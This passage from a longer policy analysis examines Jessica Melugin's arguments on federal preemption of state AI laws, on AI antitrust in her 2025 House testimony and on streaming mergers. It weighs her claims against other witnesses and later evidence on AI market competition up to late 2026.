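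She also said that states would keep their traditional powers over consumer protection, fraud, privacy and criminal misuse of AI. She saw the order as aimed at the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which other products are built. This distinction is hard to draw in practice. For example, Trump singled out a Colorado law that requires companies using high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination. Its official title begins with "Consumer Protections", and it covers companies that only use AI as well as those that develop it.

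In January 2026 Melugin and representatives of more than 40 other groups signed Americans for Prosperity's coalition letter to Congress, *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026). Most of the groups were conservative or free-market organisations, but technology trade associations such as NetChoice also signed. The signatories asked Congress to temporarily preempt certain state laws while it wrote a national framework, and said that existing laws would continue to apply. They gave no time limit, but the request was still much more modest than the ten-year moratorium Melugin had welcomed.

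Melugin called "well-crafted preemption of some state AI regulation" critical, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, but she did not want Congress to pass KOSA along with it.

### A national standard without uniform rules

Melugin opposed "one-size-fits-all" federal regulation but also wanted a single national standard. These positions are consistent if the standard is mainly an absence of AI-specific rules, with ordinary laws on matters such as fraud and privacy still in force. Her preference for letting innovation proceed and fixing problems later and her support for the moratorium both suggest that she had this kind of standard in mind. According to LawAI, the moratorium would have replaced nearly all targeted state AI regulation "with nothing".

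Melugin's positions against AI licensing and state AI laws fit together less well if Congress has to replace the state laws with federal rules. Congress has usually done so in the past, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which adds that the Supreme Court does not let Congress simply forbid states to legislate in a field. Congress must also create a federal scheme that regulates private actors in that field. Melugin would then have to say which federal rules she could accept, and she did not do so in these statements.

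Her doubts about foresight create another difficulty, because if nobody knows which AI rules will work, there is a reason to let states try different ones. Tech Policy Press' *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* makes this case, calling states "laboratories of democracy". Melugin reasonably answered that companies facing conflicting rules tend to follow the strictest. California or New York would then set the standard for everyone, and the country would learn little from the other states' experiments. Her answer applies mostly to developing models, since a company can rarely build a separate one for each state. It can much more easily change how it uses a model in one state, for example by telling patients there that AI helped with their diagnosis.

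### The states' objections and the bills in Congress

In the New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a state senator objected that Congress had done almost nothing about the public's concerns and was now considering a ban on state action. Public opinion mostly favors the states. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* cites a Gallup survey in which 80% of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development.

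Andy Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, wrote for the Washington Legal Foundation that the December order had achieved little by June 2026. The Justice Department had set up its task force, but other agencies had missed their deadlines. The one success was in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the state's AI law and the department joined the case. A court blocked enforcement, and Colorado lawmakers began replacing the law with a narrower one.

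That June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill, the Great American AI Act. For three years, it would override state laws aimed at the development of AI models, but not general laws or laws on how people use AI. This is close to the division Melugin described on the radio. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who co-chairs a House commission on AI, rejected any attempt to preempt the states.

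Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working on a broader bargain by September. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, subject to a challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws, so it would combine the preemption Melugin wanted with something close to the licensing she opposed. The negotiators had not published the bill's text.

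Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November elections. Adam Thierer, who had signed the January letter with Melugin, wrote in the R Street Institute's *What the Midterms Mean for Technology and AI* (2026) that the new Congress was unlikely to pass comprehensive AI legislation. He expected states to keep passing their own laws, with chatbots, deepfakes and algorithmic pricing among the main subjects.

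## Her April 2025 testimony on AI and competition

Melugin testified about AI and antitrust before the House Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee on 2 April 2025. The hearing examined how much competition there was among AI companies and how far the government should intervene. The subcommittee's chair, Scott Fitzgerald, a Wisconsin Republican, said in his opening statement, "This isn't a monopoly story. It's a success story," according to the official transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

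Melugin broadly agreed with him, as did two of the other three witnesses: Neil Chilson, who led AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technologies, and Joseph Coniglio, who directed antitrust work at ITIF. The fourth witness, Alvaro Bedoya, was a Democratic member of the FTC who was suing to get his post back after President Trump had recently dismissed him. *At AI Hearing, House Lawmakers Seek Regulatory Balance* (Foretek, 2025) reported that Republicans warned America could lose its lead if enforcement was heavy-handed, while Democrats asked what had changed since AI executives requested regulation.

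### Her argument

In *Jessica Melugin Testimony before House Judiciary Subcommittee on the Administrative State*, Melugin began with the bipartisan goal of keeping the United States ahead of China and other authoritarian countries in AI. She called government overreach the biggest threat to that lead. She cited state AI laws as one form of overreach, but her testimony focused on "overzealous antitrust regulation".

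Luis Correa, a California Democrat, agreed that misplaced antitrust enforcement could harm American AI companies. He saw more danger in the administration's cuts to university research, its treatment of immigrants and its tariffs. Free-market analysts usually also consider tariffs government overreach, but Melugin did not mention them.

Melugin argued for restraint on the grounds that antitrust enforcers were not "clairvoyants" and had a bad record in technology. The government sued IBM and abandoned the case after 13 years. It also sued Microsoft, and she said innovation had largely made those charges moot.

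Both cases show that lawsuits move slowly compared with the technology industry, but they are weaker evidence that the lawsuits did harm. An appeals court upheld the main finding against Microsoft in 2001, and a company may treat smaller rivals more carefully while the government is suing it. Coniglio also cited the Microsoft case but concluded that the past 40 years gave reason to be wary of assuming that markets correct themselves. Melugin left out AT&T, the telephone monopoly the government broke up in the 1980s. The payments news site PYMNTS reported that Slater, of the Justice Department, credited that break-up with a wave of innovation.

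Melugin then offered Europe as a warning, saying that eight of the world's ten largest technology companies by market value were American and none was European. She attributed this to lighter regulation and the consumer welfare standard. The count shows that American companies did better, but it cannot separate the effect of antitrust policy from those of investment, language or market size. Coniglio made a similar comparison and conceded that antitrust was "not the sole reason". Jerrold Nadler, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, offered China as a counterexample, submitting an AI Now Institute article that he said showed Chinese AI growing rapidly under stronger antitrust enforcement than America's.

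She urged the government to drop the Biden administration's "big is bad" approach. She said AI needed large companies for their research budgets and small ones for their nimbleness. She also repeated the argument from her study of mergers that start-ups needed the prospect of a sale to raise money. Antitrust law, she argued, should deal only with measurable economic harm.

Finally, she argued that AI was already competitive. OpenAI was a newcomer when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it still had the most-used language model despite competition from much larger companies. Those companies planned to spend more than $300 billion on AI in 2025, which she said was not how "entrenched monopolists" would behave. Small companies could also build on open-source models.

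Chilson gave stronger figures, saying 11 developers had produced a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2024 and the price of using leading models through software had fallen by 80% or 90% that year. The largest company in AI services for businesses held only 7% of the market.

### Bedoya's and Nadler's objections

Nadler described a different market, in which "just a few entrenched companies" controlled AI. *Testimony of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2025) explained how such control might work. An AI developer needs advanced chips, cloud computing, training data and skilled staff, so a large company that controls one of these can hold back its smaller rivals.

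Bedoya's main evidence was an FTC staff report from January 2025 on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies invested in the developers in return for equity and a share of revenue. The developers agreed to spend much of that investment on their investors' cloud services.

Such a deal gives a cloud company a reason to favour its partner when it has too few AI chips for everyone who wants to rent them. Renting to an outside start-up earns only a fee, while renting to the partner may also raise the value of the cloud company's stake. Chips were scarce. In internal documents that Bedoya quoted, cloud companies wrote that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share at steep discounts, and that the companies could not serve a growing number of start-ups.

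Melugin did not discuss these partnerships, but Coniglio did when a member asked him about Bedoya's warnings. He said it was much too early to worry about cloud companies shutting out developers, because cloud services and AI models both had plenty of competitors. He also said the partnerships gave start-ups patient investors. The documents show a chip shortage, but not that any company withheld chips to weaken a rival. They are a good reason for the FTC to keep studying the deals, which is compatible with Melugin's call for humility.

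On mergers, Nadler and Bedoya cited the attempt by chip supplier Nvidia to buy chip designer Arm. The FTC sued, and the companies dropped the deal. Bedoya said Arm was worth $40 billion at the time of the deal and $114 billion on the morning of the hearing. The AI boom raised the value of many chip companies, so Arm's rise in value does not prove the FTC right. Arm was also an established business, unlike the start-ups whose funding worried Melugin.

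Bedoya and Melugin agreed that existing law already applies to AI. He cited the FTC's order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, issued after the agency said the company's system had produced thousands of false matches. Melugin told members that fraud and price-fixing were still illegal whatever technology people used. But applying existing law only after harm occurs requires a capable enforcer, and Nadler argued that the president was crippling the FTC by dismissing its Democratic members. Melugin did not address the dismissals.

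Bedoya considered competition between AI and workers the most important problem. He said companies were recording call center staff and scanning film extras in ways that could help replace them, and he wanted a workplace privacy law. Melugin objected to using antitrust law for such problems, so her testimony did not directly conflict with his proposal.

### Questions from members

Fitzgerald asked Melugin why the United States should not copy Europe. "It's kind of the European Union to have run this experiment for us," she replied. She said the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, had hurt small companies most, and that American companies had released AI products late in Europe because they were unsure whether they complied with its rules.

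Lance Gooden, a Texas Republican, asked whether President Biden had bypassed Congress with his executive order on AI. Melugin said yes and called it "always a mistake" to restrict innovators with rules that had not gone through Congress or the courts. She said she would have opposed the order even if she had agreed with its rules. Eight months later she supported President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Trump's order placed no new duties on developers, so the two positions are not strictly contradictory, but she was more willing to accept presidential action when it reduced regulation.

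Her exchange with Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican, showed the limits of her opposition to regulation. She told him that burdens on American developers would leave much of the world using Chinese products. But when he raised the use of copyrighted work to train AI, she called these concerns "very valid" and said Congress might need to adjust the law. She also accepted that Congress might consider new privacy legislation when problems arose. She said some people would lose their jobs to automation and hoped that the wider gains would compensate "in some way", but did not say how those people would share in them.

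Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, asked what had changed since OpenAI's chief executive requested regulation in 2023, and called Melugin, Chilson and Coniglio lobbyists. Melugin replied that she was not a lobbyist. Johnson said her funding came from the industry, then moved on before she could answer his question. She had argued earlier that established companies ask for rules to keep out competitors, which could have answered it.

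Correa sent written questions to all four witnesses. The House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that the committee posted Melugin's answers on 17 April. The printed transcript lists her answers but does not reproduce them.

### AI competition by late 2026

Later evidence mostly supports Melugin on competition among companies that make AI models. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 above all of OpenAI's models. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users that September, and Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

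Prices matter most under the consumer welfare standard, and AI prices have fallen quickly. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests was falling about 13-fold a year. Better chips and methods would have lowered costs even without much competition, but a company without rivals would have had less reason to pass the savings on to customers.

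Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also compete with the leaders. Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the strongest one in early December 2026 came from the Chinese company Moonshot. This supports Melugin's claim about competition but not her hopes for American leadership. She had asked Cline whether he wanted the world to build on American or Chinese products, and small companies that want the best downloadable model now have a reason to choose a Chinese one.

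Competition is much weaker among the companies that supply AI developers. At the hearing, Melugin described competition as thriving at every level, including hardware. In November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua, or about 56 cents of profit per dollar of revenue. Margins that high normally attract rivals, and when they last, it is usually because rivals find it hard to enter the market. Leading developers also need billions of dollars and a lot of cloud computing. OpenAI and Anthropic, Google's main challengers in AI models, got much of both from Microsoft, Amazon and, in Anthropic's case, Google itself.

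### Spending as evidence of competition

Heavy spending suggests that companies do not feel safe, as Melugin argued, but it does not show how many of them the market can support. The law article *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* points out that high fixed costs push AI towards concentration even when nobody breaks the law. It cites an estimate of about $100 million for training GPT-4.

Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 500 million customers and a developer earns $100 a year, after running costs, from each one it serves.

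| | Cheaper race | Costlier race |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of keeping up with the leaders | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| Customers a developer needs to break even | 100 million | 250 million |
| Developers the market can support | 5 | 2 |
| Total yearly spending | $50 billion | $50 billion |

Total spending is the same in both cases, so a figure like $300 billion is not enough to tell whether a market has five competitors or two. Rivalry may also drive up the cost, in which case fierce competition today could leave fewer companies later.

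In July, Melugin (2025) wrote in *Current Antitrust Actions Endanger America's AI Edge* that large technology companies' AI spending that year was $320 billion, and that a great deal of it came from existing businesses such as search and social media advertising. The government was trying to break up those businesses. The FTC wanted Meta to sell Instagram, which had brought in $32.4 billion in 2021, or 27% of the company's revenue, and the Justice Department wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser and parts of its advertising business. She argued that if the government won, it would cut off the money that paid for America's lead in AI.

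This weakens her April testimony to Congress. Federal judges had already ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in search and in parts of online advertising. Melugin disagreed with both rulings, but if the judges were right, monopoly profits were paying for some of the spending she had treated as evidence against monopoly. She could reply that Google spends on AI because it fears losing its search users to chatbots. That is plausible, and it would mean that Google's position in search is less secure than it looks, but it would not show that Google had gained or kept that position lawfully.

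The article also fits poorly with Melugin's view that antitrust should ignore "ambiguous and vague social goals". Beating China in AI is a national goal, and it does not determine whether Google's contracts harmed consumers. She argued separately that none of the cases showed such harm, which is the argument her standard requires. A court can hardly excuse an illegal monopoly because its owner spends the profits well, so her point about AI funding adds little to that argument.

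Slater opposed protecting large companies for the nation's sake. "National champions are too often national chokepoints," she said, according to PYMNTS. Sokler (2025), an antitrust lawyer at Mintz, concluded after one of Slater's speeches that September that the Justice Department still wanted an active role in AI.

Melugin's prediction remains untested. The FTC lost its case against Meta, and in September 2025 the judge in the search case declined to make Google sell Chrome. AI companies also had other sources of money. Chilson had told the subcommittee that American AI start-ups raised more than $97 billion in 2024, although some of that came from the same large companies.

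### A second hearing, on streaming

Melugin testified to the same subcommittee again on 7 January 2026, this time about competition in digital streaming. POPVOX lists this appearance, and the House Judiciary Committee's *Full Stream Ahead* (2026) confirms it. Netflix had recently agreed to buy Warner Bros.' studio and streaming business. Melugin still described herself as an Innovators Network Foundation fellow at the time.

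In *Written Statement of Jessica Melugin*, Melugin (2026) recalled that the video rental chain Blockbuster dropped its bid for a rival, Hollywood Entertainment, in 2005 under pressure from antitrust authorities. Netflix already had three million subscribers renting DVDs by post, and the market was moving away from rental shops. She argued that regulators were no better placed to predict the next change and would also struggle to define the market, since streaming services compete with YouTube and ordinary television for people's time.

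Blockbuster is a better example than IBM or Microsoft because Melugin could name the competitor that regulators had underestimated. Rising prices are harder for her to explain. Fitzgerald, who was open to mergers that benefited consumers, cited a Wall Street Journal finding that the top streaming services had raised prices by an average of 87% since 2019. Melugin's written statement did not discuss the increase. The services may have charged too little at first, since Fitzgerald said many had run at a loss for years.
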